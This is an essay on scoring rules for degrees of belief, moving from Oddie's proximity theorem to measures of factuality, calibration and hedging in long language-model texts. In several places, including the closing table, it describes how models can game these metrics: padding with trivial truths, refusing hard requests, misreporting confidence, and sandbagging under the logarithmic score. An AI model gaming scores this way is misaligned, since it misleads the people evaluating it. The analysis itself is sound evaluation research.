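Under the simple Brier score, which counts all statements equally, being certain of a false state nearest the truth earns a penalty of 0.53. Spreading belief evenly over all the false states earns a penalty of 0.35 in Oddie's figures (the exact value is 0.356). The person who spreads her belief gets the better score even though she gives a third of it to the state that is wrong about everything. Counting only "hot" and "rainy" narrows the difference but doesn't eliminate it. The absolute gap, which is not a proper score, satisfies the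 principle in this table.

### The proof

The theorem covers any score that meets the following conditions, most of which philosophers already accepted:

- The penalty falls as confidence in a true statement rises, and rises with confidence in a false one.
- Giving 70% to a true statement costs the same as giving 30% to a false one, and likewise for every other percentage.
- The penalty for a single statement runs from 0 to 1.
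- The total is a weighted sum of the penalties for the separate statements.
- No weight is negative, the tautology "hot or not hot" doesn't have all the weight, and statements with the same pattern of distances, such as "hot" and "rainy", have equal weights.

Oddie proves that no proper score of this kind satisfies his principle in the weather example.

The proof begins with m, the penalty for stating 50%, which is the same whether the statement is true or false. Someone who is 50% sure can state 0% instead. Her penalty is then 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so she expects 1/2 on average. Under a proper score, this can't be lower than the penalty for stating 50%, so m is at most 1/2.

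It can't be exactly 1/2 either. If it were, every report would have to cost someone who is 50% sure at least 1/2 on average. For any report, the penalty T if the statement is true and the penalty F if it is false would then add up to at least 1. Now take someone who is 30% sure. An honest report costs her

0.3T + 0.7F = 0.3(T + F) + 0.4F

on average, which is more than 0.3. Stating 0% costs her exactly 0.3, so honesty wouldn't pay. A proper score that meets the other conditions therefore has m below 1/2. For the Brier score it is 1/4.

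The next step compares certainty of "hot and dry" with an even split between "hot and dry" and "cool and rainy". Let each of the four complete states have weight a. Let "hot", "rainy" and their opposites have weight b each, "hot if and only if rainy" and its opposite weight c each, and the four statements that rule out just one state weight e each. The costs are

certainty: 2a + 2b + 2c + 2e

even split: (1 + 2m)a + 4mb + 2c + (1 + 2m)e

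The penalty for certainty is larger by (1 − 2m)(a + 2b + e). The two false states are equally near the truth, so under Proximity the penalty for being certain of one of them can't exceed the penalty for the split. Since 1 − 2m is positive and no weight is negative, a, b and e must all be zero. Only "hot if and only if rainy" and its opposite can still affect the score.

But a score based on those two statements alone violates the principle in another way. Certainty in "hot and dry" now receives a penalty of 2c, while an even split between "hot and dry" and "cool and dry" receives a smaller penalty of 2mc, although "hot and dry" is nearer the truth. The split does better because "cool and dry" makes "hot if and only if rainy" true. No choice of weights avoids both this failure and the earlier one.

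Oddie also considers weights that change with the truth, giving more weight to statements closer to the true state. For these he needs a second principle, that replacing one possibility in an answer with a nearer one always brings the answer closer to the truth. The same comparison then forces the weights of "hot" and "cool" to zero, although "hot" was supposed to have more weight than "cool".

The result matters to philosophers who try to derive the rules of rational belief from the aim of accuracy. One such rule is that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. The proofs of these rules rely on proper scores, so they would lose a premise if every genuine measure of accuracy had to satisfy Proximity.

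### Whether spreading belief deserves credit

The usual reply is to reject Proximity. Dunn (2018) argues in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* that someone who moves from an even spread over three false states to certainty in one of them has overcommitted to a specific falsehood. Accuracy means giving low probability to falsehoods as well as high probability to the truth. Both distributions give the truth no probability, but the even spread gives each false state only a third.

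In *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, Schoenfield (2022) makes the same objection with a simpler case. Suppose the true number of planets is 3. One person is certain that there are 4, and another gives 2 and 4 a 50% chance each. Both put all their belief in numbers that are off by one, so under Proximity the second person can't be more accurate than the first. Schoenfield sees no reason to accept this, because we can value closeness to the truth and also care how evenly someone spreads her belief over the false answers.

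For such questions, she proposes scoring only statements of the form "there are at most m planets". Adding up the Brier scores for these statements gives the ranked probability score, though she doesn't use that name. Like the CRPS, it is the average distance from the truth minus a credit for admitting uncertainty. The table shows both parts for several beliefs when the true number is 3.

| Belief | Average distance | Credit for spread | Ranked probability score |
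|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half on 2, half on 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Certain of 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Half on 1, half on 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Half on 2, half on 5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The person split between 2 and 4 gets a penalty of 0.5 and the person certain of 4 gets a penalty of 1, so the score violates Proximity. It still rewards nearness to the truth, since certainty of 4 is penalized half as much as certainty of 5, and a split between 2 and 4 half as much as a split between 1 and 5. Schoenfield proves more generally that if two people give the truth the same probability and spread their belief equally evenly over the false statements that count, the one whose belief is nearer the truth gets the better score.

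Schoenfield takes a practical argument for giving credit for evenness from earlier work on scoring rules. Suppose a person is offered a ticket that pays £1 if some statement is true, at a price drawn at random between £0 and £1. She buys whenever the price is below x, her probability for the statement. If the statement is false, she loses whatever she paid, so her average loss is x²/2 pounds. If she is certain of one falsehood, she therefore loses 50p on average. If she gives 50% each to two falsehoods and is offered a ticket on each, she loses only 25p in total on average. The argument applies to people who face many decisions at unknown odds, but not to someone who only wants a single best guess.

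A better reason for the credit is that without it, people could improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. In another of Schoenfield's examples, a person's evidence supports a 90% chance that there are eight planets and a 10% chance that there is one. If the score were just the average distance from the truth, she would expect a penalty of 1.26 for reporting those beliefs, but only 0.78 if she moved the 10% from one planet to seven. She has no evidence for seven, and moving the 10% there would lower her expected penalty only because seven is closer than one to eight, the likely answer.

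Under the ranked probability score, where lower is better, she expects 0.63 for the honest report and 0.69 for the altered one. If there are eight planets, the altered report still scores better, 0.01 against 0.07. So the score can reward closeness to the truth once the answer is known without giving her a reason to misreport her beliefs.

The credit can be too generous for a reader who mainly cares about nearness. When the truth is 3, someone certain of 2 scores 1. If she moves half her belief to 5, which is further away, her score improves to 0.75 (lower is better). Schoenfield gives a subtler case in which two people assign the same set of percentages to the false answers. The one who puts a larger percentage on a nearer number gets the worse score, because her errors are less evenly spread over the "at most" statements. Schoenfield accepts such results as a consequence of using proper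 scores.

### Which statements should count

The replies to Oddie also require someone to choose which statements matter. Dunn thinks the choice depends on the interests of the people who hold the beliefs or score them. He imagines a forecaster on an evening that turns out both rainy and windy. She gives 10% to that outcome and 30% each to rain only, wind only and neither. She then rules out "neither" and scales up the rest, so her probabilities for rain and for wind each rise from 40% to 57%. Anyone who cares about rain and wind separately will say she has become more accurate.

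But her probability that rain and wind will both come or both stay away has fallen from 40% to 14%. Someone who cares mainly about whether rain and wind go together will say she has become less accurate, because for that person "neither" is closer to "both" than "rain only" is.

Schoenfield shows that counting all ranges equally distorts the distances between answers, even though "there are between five and eight planets" seems as important as "there are at most eight". Suppose there can only be 1, 2, 3 or 4 planets, which allows ten different ranges, and the truth is 1. Someone certain of 3 and someone certain of 4 are each wrong about six of the ten. The person who says 3 gets no credit for being nearer, because 3 is in the middle of the scale and belongs to more ranges than 4 does. Scoring each statement by the absolute gap between confidence and truth gives the same tie, so the distortion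 comes from the choice of statements, not from propriety.

Even for numbers, the right way to measure distance from the truth depends on the question. If 15 guests came to a party, 14 would normally be a closer guess than 13. But Schoenfield points out that 13 is closer if the host was planning a game played in pairs, because 13 and 15 are both odd. Mărginean (2026) gives similar examples in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*. If there are 90 human legs in a house and everyone there has two, "94" seems a better answer than "91". Romania's national day marks an event in 1918, and he thinks 1859 might be a better guess for the year than 1929, because 1859 was another major date in the country's history. He doubts that any single formula can fit all such cases.

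These judgments may mix up how close an answer is with how much the person who gave it seems to know. "1859" suggests someone has learned some Romanian history, but it is 59 years out. A scorer would have to decide whether to reward closeness or apparent knowledge.

Sometimes no wrong answer is closer to the truth than another, so there is no closeness to reward. Douven's *Scoring in Context* describes three colleagues who predict a student's exam grade. The student gets a C. The table gives each score as a plain sum, and lower is better. Douven divides two of the scores by constants, which doesn't change the order.

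| | A | B | C | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Emma | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Frank | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.45 |

David, Emma and Frank all gave the correct grade, a C, 40%, so the logarithmic score rates them equally. The Brier score ranks Frank first because he spread the remaining 60% evenly. The ranked probability score ranks David first because he put most of his remaining 60% on a B, the closest grade to a C. That seems right for grades. But if the same percentages were forecasts of which of three candidates would become president of the university, and the third candidate won, David and Emma would have done equally well. The ranked probability score would rank them differently only because of the order in which the candidates were listed. Douven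 concludes that no single score is right for every question.

### Whether a score has to be proper

A scorer who gave up propriety could treat distance in more ways. Douven considers a version of the Brier score whose weights depend on which answer is correct, so that it penalizes probability on a distant wrong answer more than probability on a near one. He proves that every score of this type is improper. With the weights in his example, David expects a penalty of 0.123 if he reports his real beliefs about the grade, but 0.118 if he reports 14.6%, 54.8% and 30.6% instead.

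If David used this score to check his own beliefs, he would keep revising them. Each new set of percentages would make another set look better, until he arrived at 8.3% for an A, 83.3% for a B and 8.3% for a C. The weights alone determine these final percentages, so Emma and Frank would end up with the same ones, although they began with different beliefs and nobody had learned anything about the student.

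Douven calls this absurd, but he doesn't think it rules out improper scores for every purpose. A television network might compare the past forecasts of several job applicants. If the applicants didn't know how their forecasts would be scored, they couldn't have adjusted them to the score, so the network can use whatever score best fits what it wants from a forecaster. This defence fails once the forecasters learn how the network scores them.

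A more ambitious argument against requiring propriety comes from education. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, point out that teachers who value accuracy still mark tests in different ways. Some don't penalize wrong answers, which encourages guessing. Others deduct points for them, which may suit the training of doctors. Some let students earn or lose more on answers they are sure of. Valuing accuracy doesn't settle which scheme to use, so teachers choose according to what else they want to encourage.

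Daoust and Côté-Bouchard argue that the same is true of scores for degrees of belief. Their "liberal" rule raises the gap between probability and truth to the power 3/2, and their "conservative" rule cubes it. Under both rules, the score improves as the probability moves towards the truth, from the worst score for certainty of a falsehood to a perfect score for certainty of the truth. But neither rule is proper, because someone who is 70% sure gets the best expected score by stating about 84% under the liberal rule and about 60% under the conservative one.

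They think an improper rule sometimes fits intuition better. Suppose three statements are all true. One weather channel gives them probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40%, and another gives them 100%, 100% and 10%. Lower scores are better, and the Brier score puts the first channel slightly ahead, with 0.77 against 0.81, but they would rather watch the second. The liberal rule puts the second channel ahead, with 0.85 against 1.07.

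Defenders of propriety reply that someone who scored her own beliefs by an improper rule would expect other beliefs to be more accurate than the ones she has, as David does. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard answer that anyone who makes this argument is valuing self-trust or coherence as well as accuracy. This is awkward for philosophers who hold that accuracy is the only thing of value in a belief, but less so for someone who just wants people to report what they believe. That person has a reason to require propriety even if it doesn't follow from the value of accuracy.

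Dropping propriety isn't enough to satisfy Oddie's principle either. The fixed-weights part of his proof uses propriety only to show that the penalty for stating 50% is less than half the maximum. That penalty is 0.35 under the liberal rule and 0.125 under the conservative one, so both rules violate Proximity in the weather example too. The absolute gap avoids this because its penalty for stating 50% is exactly half the maximum.

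### What the theorem leaves possible

Oddie's theorem shows that, in the weather example, a proper score that meets his conditions can't guarantee that a person will never lose by moving all her belief to the nearest false state. The theorem doesn't stop a proper score from ranking certainty of a near falsehood above certainty of a distant one, or from giving credit for nearness when two people are equally right and equally hedged.

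Oddie's result also depends on the score being additive, meaning that it sums separate penalties for separate statements. He leaves open whether another kind of proper score could satisfy Proximity, though he thinks the prospects are poor. He shows that removing the upper limit on penalties doesn't help. The logarithmic score, for example, normally gives the same infinite penalty for certainty in a falsehood, whether that falsehood is near the truth or far from it.

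Unlimited penalties are less of a problem when a person gives the truth some probability. Schoenfield had found proper scores that reward nearness to the truth for particular kinds of distance, such as how far an answer is from the true number of planets or how many weather facts it gets wrong. In *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, McCutcheon proves that a strictly proper score can reward nearness for any finite set of possibilities with distances between them.

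His method treats each pair of possibilities as a single answer, applies the logarithmic score, and adds up the results, giving more weight to pairs that are close together. A forecaster who puts probability on an answer near the truth gets credit for it when the method treats that answer and the truth as one. In the earlier example, the person was born in 1879, and suppose the only alternatives are 1880 and 1780. If the weight for each pair is 1/(1 + distance in years), a forecaster who gives 40% to 1879 and 60% to 1880 scores 0.02, while one who puts the 60% on 1780 scores 0.47, where lower is better.

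Anyone who assigns zero probability to the truth still gets an infinite penalty, so McCutcheon's score can't rank the people in the weather table. He leaves open whether a score with limited penalties could give the same guarantee for every set of distances.

Mărginean defends a single measure that covers both confidence and closeness. He proposes giving up Proximity and limiting which statements enter the Brier score, a condition he calls Basicality. He claims that this limit also blocks a step in Oddie's proof. The weather table shows that counting only "hot" and "rainy" is not enough to satisfy Proximity. Giving temperature twice the weight of rain doesn't help either, since certainty of "hot and dry" then gets a penalty of 0.33, while an even split between "hot and dry" and "cool and rainy" gets 0.25. Anyone who defends a single proper measure with this restriction therefore still has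 to argue, as Dunn and Schoenfield do, that the person who hedged deserves the better score.

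## Long answers with many claims and hedges

A biography written by a language model can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, so a single mark or confidence level doesn't describe it well. Researchers usually split such a text into short claims and check each one, but some ask what a reader would believe after reading it. Every score for a long text depends on how much weight each claim gets, which again raises the philosophers' question of which statements should count.

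### Splitting a text into claims

*FActScore* (2023) set the pattern. A language model splits each text into "atomic facts", which are short statements containing one piece of information each. The sentence "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" gives her nationality, her profession and her date of birth. A checker then looks for each claim in a source such as Wikipedia. If the source supports S of the n claims, the text scores

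S / n

and a model's FActScore is its average over all the requests it answers.

Splitting a long answer into claims rather than sentences greatly changes the results. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for 500 biographies. About 72% of the claims were right, but only 46% of the sentences were, because one false claim can make a whole sentence wrong.

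SAFE, a checker from 2024, replaced the fixed source with a set number of Google searches for each claim. Some newer checkers use a language model to choose what to look up. The one in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* searches Wikipedia this way, and its verdicts matched human labels on most of 500 test claims.

FActScore measures precision, the share of a text's claims that are right, but not recall, the share of relevant facts that the text includes. As *FActScore* acknowledges, a model can therefore raise its score by writing less or by refusing difficult requests. The measure also gives all claims equal weight, according to *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version. For example, "She was a person" counts for as much as her date of birth.

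### A target number of facts

The researchers who built SAFE also proposed F1@K, which adds a target of K supported claims:

precision = S / n

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is above K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A text with no supported claims scores 0. The table compares four texts with a target of 20.

| Text | Claims | Right | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
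| Long | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Short, plus 15 trivial truths | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Long, plus 20 trivial truths | 40 | 35 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The target stops a model from scoring well with a very short answer, but it also increases the reward for padding. Adding fifteen statements such as "she was a person" and "she lived on Earth" raises the short text's score from the worst in the table to perfect.

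F1@K also rewards guessing below the target. When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (n + K). As with SimpleQA's F-score, adding a claim then raises the score on average if the claim's chance of being right is more than half the current score. For the short text, that threshold is 20%. Above the target, a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be right than the average claim so far. This discourages guesses, but trivial truths still help because they raise the share of claims that are right.

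The choice of K, the target number of facts, can reverse a ranking. The short text scores higher than the long one when K is 6 or less. A suitable K depends on how much the reader wants to know. Someone who asked for two sentences about Earhart, for example, wouldn't want 20 facts.

### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

Counting claims doesn't measure how confidently the text states them. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge a text by what it leads people to believe. For example, a doctor who has to decide on a treatment might read a model's note that gives Condition A a 60% chance, and use that figure to forecast the diagnosis. A model is linguistically calibrated for a reader if the forecasts the reader makes from its texts are calibrated.

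Under this definition, a claim matters if it helps to answer a question that the reader later faces, so the choice of questions replaces the weights. Nobody has to split the text or decide what each claim is worth. Calibration can also differ from one reader to another.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, in three steps:

1. They took questions from the trivia set TriviaQA and had a language model turn each one into a request for a paragraph. One request was for a paragraph about the classic book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel. (The answer is *Treasure Island*.)
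2. Llama wrote many paragraphs for each request. Another language model merged them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the band Alt-J and 5% named Blur, the merged paragraph reported roughly those chances. Llama then trained on the merged paragraphs.
3. In reinforcement learning, Llama wrote a paragraph and a simulated reader used it to answer the original question. The reader listed the possible answers and gave each a probability. Llama's reward depended on the probability given to the correct answer.

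The main part of the reward in the last step was

log f(y) − λ × |1 − Σ f|

where f(y) is the reader's probability for the correct answer, Σ f is the total probability for all the answers listed, and λ is a number above 1. Without the second term, a paragraph could do well by making the reader 100% sure of several answers at once. With it, the reward is strictly proper.

The logarithmic score gave models an incentive to be wrong on purpose when they rated their own answers, but it doesn't here because the question and its correct answer are fixed in advance.

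For comparison, Band and colleagues trained another copy of Llama on the same questions, rewarding paragraphs that contained the right answer. The table shows both models' results. The readers were language models except in the second row, and were told to ignore what they already knew. For the biographies, a language model checked each claim separately.

| Test | Accuracy, trained for facts | Calibration error, trained for facts | Accuracy, trained for forecasts | Calibration error, trained for forecasts |
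|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% | 0.37 | 64.7% | 0.11 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 0.40 | 60.1% | 0.12 |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 64.1% | 0.36 | 65.7% | 0.09 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 56.1% | 0.44 | 56.9% | 0.21 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 38.0% | 0.62 | 38.9% | 0.34 |
| Biographies | 39.9% | 0.60 | 46.8% | 0.27 |

The model trained for forecasts was at least as accurate on every test and much better calibrated. But nearly any hedging would have improved on the other model's calibration. That model's calibration error equals its error rate in every row, which means its texts left readers almost 100% sure of everything.

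A better test of the reinforcement learning is to compare the model before and after it. On TriviaQA, the calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.11 and accuracy rose from 61.0% to 64.7%. Instructing OpenAI's GPT-4 to express uncertainty as probabilities had a much smaller effect, lowering its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.21.

On TriviaQA, readers' confidence varied widely and accuracy rose with confidence, so the low calibration error didn't come from assigning the same confidence to everything.

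Calibration was worse on subjects less like trivia. If the error on BioASQ was all overconfidence, readers were on average about 73% sure of answers that were right 39% of the time.

The higher accuracy on biographies comes partly from vagueness. Band and colleagues note that their models made more claims that were less precise but still counted as correct. A sample biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne called it "certain" that he had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars. It expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, though he was born in South Africa. That hedge would mislead a reader because it leaves out the correct answer.

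A well-calibrated text is also not always the most useful one. GPT-4's ordinary paragraphs gave readers the right answer to 78% of the TriviaQA questions, so a reader who believed them completely would get a Brier score of 0.22. The small model's accuracy was about 65%, and a perfectly calibrated reader who was 65% sure of each of its answers would get 0.23, which is slightly worse. The small model's text could still score better than GPT-4's, but only if readers could tell from its hedges which answers to doubt.

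This training requires access to a model's weights, which companies often keep private. Several 2026 papers address parts of the problem without it by studying the hedges models already use, rewriting finished answers, or estimating confidence in each claim.

### Hedges that match the model's own confidence

A hedge such as "probably" can match how often the model is right, which is what Band and colleagues wanted. It can also match how sure the model is, whether or not it is right. Researchers call this faithful calibration. Yona, Aharoni and Geva, who also developed GRANOLA QA, proposed a way to measure it in another 2024 paper. For a text with n claims, the score is

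faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σᵢ |dᵢ − cᵢ|

where dᵢ is how sure the wording of claim i sounds, from 0 to 1, and cᵢ is the model's own confidence in it. To estimate cᵢ, the tester asks the model the same thing K more times and counts the replies that contradict the claim:

cᵢ = 1 − (contradicting replies / K)

Suppose a text makes two claims. It states the first flatly (d = 1), but 4 of 10 further replies contradict that claim (c = 0.6). It hedges the second with "perhaps" (say d = 0.4), and 5 of 10 replies contradict that claim (c = 0.5). The gaps between d and c are 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.25, so the faithfulness score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

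A faithful answer can still be wrong. Gemma gave the same wrong birth year for Harold Urey in all 20 replies, so stating that year without a hedge would be perfectly faithful. A reader deciding how much to trust the year needs a hedge that matches the model's accuracy. Faithful hedges help that reader only to the extent that the model's replies agree more often when they are right.

The measure relies on how sure a phrase sounds to people, but a model might use words differently. If a model used "perhaps" only when it was 80% confident, its users could learn to read the word as 80%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such model-specific meanings in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's own confidence over the sentences containing it, then tested how well that average predicted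 the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

The predictions were off by 8–16 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and by 12–29 points on other datasets. For GPT-5, the error rose from 11 to 26 points. For 10 of the 13 models, the same words clearly tended to go with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. A user who learned what "perhaps" meant on easy questions would therefore misread it on hard ones.

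Different hedges also meant nearly the same level of confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the hedges' average confidences was only 8–29% of their mean. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest prediction errors, but mainly because its hedges differed so little in average confidence. Their spread was 8%, one of the smallest.

The order of the words, from least to most confident, looked more stable across datasets, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for most models. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the "words". Without it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, though it barely changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For many of these models, the presence or absence of a hedge seems to be a more dependable signal than the choice of hedge.

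### Rewriting an answer to fit its confidence

If a model chooses its hedges badly, another program can choose them. Yeh, Dong and colleagues do this for short answers in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026). They estimate the confidence in an answer, for example from how often the model repeats it in 20 replies, and correct that estimate using other questions with known answers. Then they search a prepared list for phrases that express the corrected confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer with those phrases.

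For the list, three small language models rated how sure each phrase sounded in a variety of sentences. Each entry gives the average rating and how much the ratings varied, because readers can differ over what "likely" means.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method with five open models. When they used agreement among replies as the starting estimate, rewriting reduced the calibration error of the wording by 50% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, 59% on the reading test SQuAD 2.0 and 45% on TruthfulQA. When they fitted the correction to one of these tests and applied it to another, the error still fell by 30–62%. The method also did better than telling the model to hedge. However, the three small models that rated the phrases also judged the rewritten answers, so human readers might see a smaller improvement, although Yeh and colleagues did check the models' ratings against human ones on a separate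 set.

They also introduce a measure called Faithfulness Divergence, which has a different meaning from faithful calibration. It measures how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was right, with a larger penalty when readers agree on how sure the wording sounds. Lower is better. If the readers agree closely and m is the confidence they perceive, it comes to about

(1 − m) / 2m for a right answer

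m / 2(1 − m) for a wrong one

This measure isn't a proper score, because an answer that is 90% likely to be right gets an expected penalty of 0.50 if it sounds 90% sure but only 0.30 if it sounds 75% sure. Training a model on it would teach the model to hedge too much. The fall in calibration error is better evidence that the rewriting works.

### Estimating confidence in each claim

A program has to find the doubtful claims in a long text before it can hedge or remove them. Bouchard and colleagues compared several methods for doing this on texts from five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model also wrote 10 more replies to every request. The table shows how well the best version of each method separated right claims from wrong ones, as a range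 of areas under the ROC curve across the five models.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the other replies imply the claim | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Build a network linking claims to replies | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Turn the claim into a question and ask it several times | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Checking the other replies directly is the best choice for most purposes because it does about as well as the network method without having to split all those replies into claims. Five extra replies were nearly as good as ten. Asking the model to state its confidence in each claim worked less well than either method, but better than turning claims into questions.

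The question method can wrongly flag a true claim when its question has several correct answers, the same problem as in Wang and colleagues' headache-drug example. Katherine Ryan, for instance, is a comedian, writer and actor. If a text calls her an actor and the program prompts the model for her profession, the model may correctly answer "comedian", and the program counts the mismatch as a sign of error.

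The best version of direct checking lowers confidence when other replies leave a claim out, even if none of them contradicts it. For every model and on both sets of texts, it beat a version that counted only contradictions. This suggests that a detail that appears in only one biography is more likely to be invented. Work on faithful calibration usually estimates a model's own confidence by counting only contradictions, so it may miss this warning sign.

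Most of the methods ranked claims better than they estimated probabilities. Calibration errors were rarely below 0.1, and for some network measures they were above 0.6. Bouchard and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to rank and filter claims rather than treating them as probabilities.

Filtering out low-confidence claims can greatly improve precision, but it can also remove many true claims. Removing the less confident half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims raised the share that were right from 72% to about 90%. Of every 50 claims removed, about 27 were right.

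This would clearly improve the FActScore but might not improve F1@K. For a text with 25 claims, about the average in these tests, F1@20 would fall from 0.80 to 0.69.

When a long text leads to a single checkable answer, such as the solution to a physics problem, one confidence for the whole text may be enough. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared four ways of estimating this confidence on 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models. Only agreement on the final answer across repeated attempts was well calibrated. Stated confidence was nearly always high, and for models without special training in reasoning it had no relation to accuracy. However, agreement on the final answer doesn't show which step of the argument is doubtful.

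### Making doubtful claims vaguer

Deleting a doubtful claim also deletes whatever was right in it. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The telescope had taken pictures of such planets, but not the first ones, so a vaguer version of the claim would have been true.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv use this example in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* and call their solution selective abstraction. A model writes a text, splits it into claims and states its confidence in each one. For each claim whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, the model writes several vaguer versions and rates its confidence in those too. A program keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or deletes the claim if there is none. The model then combines the remaining claims into a new text.

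To measure how much information survives, they ask how many people, places or other things of the same kind a claim could describe. If there are E things in total and the claim is true of E′ of them, its information is

I = 1 − log E′ / log E

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. "Is a person" scores 0, so this measure gives no credit for the kind of padding that raises F1@K. The measure equals Ellinger and Groh's score for a correct answer when the most detailed answer leaves only one possibility.

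A text's information is the sum of the information in its claims after duplicates are removed. This can still count the same information twice when claims overlap. If "born in London" and "born in England" both remain, their information adds up to 0.67, although someone who knows the first learns nothing from the second.

Goren and colleagues then plot the share of claims that are wrong against the share of the original information that remains, for a range of thresholds. The table gives the area under this curve, multiplied by 100, when the program deletes doubtful claims and when it makes them vaguer. Lower values are better. LongFact is a set of requests for detailed answers on 38 subjects.

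| Model | Biographies, deleting | Biographies, vaguer | LongFact, deleting | LongFact, vaguer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Making doubtful claims vaguer outperformed deleting them for every model, by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. The largest improvement was 36%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. Most of this advantage doesn't depend on the ordered series of vaguer versions. The full method outperformed a simpler one, in which the model could revise or remove each doubtful claim, by an average of only 7–8%.

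The method also did better than DRAG, which merges several replies into one. When both kept the same amount of information, the method's share of wrong claims was 16 percentage points lower on biographies and 26 points lower on LongFact.

Some of the advantage over deletion may come from how the test counts errors. It weights claims by information when measuring how much information remains, but counts all claims equally when measuring the share that are wrong. Vague true claims therefore lower the error rate, as trivial claims do under FActScore. Human and model judges generally preferred the rewritten texts to the originals, which suggests that the method improves more than the test score, but the strength of the preference varied between models.

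A user can choose an acceptable share of wrong claims instead of a confidence threshold. The program then finds a suitable threshold using sample requests whose claims it has already checked. In tests, the share of wrong claims on new requests was close to the target on average, though any one biography could have many more errors.

The results depend on how well the model's confidence identifies its mistakes. Goren and colleagues use stated confidence, which did better in their tests than methods based on the model's word probabilities. Bouchard and colleagues' results suggest that agreement with other replies might do better still, but it would require generating those replies for every text. Neither method would catch a mistake that a model both repeats and states confidently.

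## How the choice of score changes which system ranks first

Four invented systems show how much a ranking depends on the score. Each answers the same 100 questions, which ask for the exact day on which someone was born:

- A names a day every time, states 60% confidence and is right 60 times.
- B names a day every time, states 95% and is right 70 times.
- C gives only the century, states 99% and is right 99 times.
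- D names a day 30 times, states 100% and is always right. It declines the other 70 questions.

The last two rows of the table use Ellinger and Groh's points for information, which give 1 for a correct day and 0.18 for a correct century. Bold marks the best result in each row.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, any correct answer | 60% | 70% | **99%** | 30% |
| Accuracy, exact day only | 60% | **70%** | 0% | 30% |
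| Right minus wrong (centuries count) | 20 | 40 | **98** | 30 |
| Calibration error | **0** | 0.25 | **0** | **0** |
| Brier score on attempted answers | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.01 | **0** |
| Utility, error penalty of 1 | 0.20 | **0.40** | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Utility, error penalty of 3 | −0.60 | −0.20 | 0.15 | **0.30** |

B has the highest utility when a wrong answer loses one point, although it is the only miscalibrated system. D has the highest utility when a wrong answer loses three points. C ranks first on accuracy if any correct answer counts, but last if only the exact day counts.

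### What each score leaves out

Each of these scores treats something different as an error, and a developer could raise most of them without making the system more useful.

| Score | What counts as an error | What it leaves out | Easy way to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, any correct answer | Anything except a true answer | Detail, confidence | Give the century |
| Accuracy, exact day only | Anything except the right day | Confidence, the harm a wrong day does | Guess when unsure |
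| Right minus wrong | A false answer | Detail, confidence | Give the century |
| Calibration error | A gap between confidence and the share right | Knowledge, detail | Always state the usual success rate |
| Brier score on attempted answers | A gap between confidence and the outcome | Detail, declined questions | Answer only when certain |
| Utility | A false answer | Stated confidence | Favour a level of detail that earns too many points |

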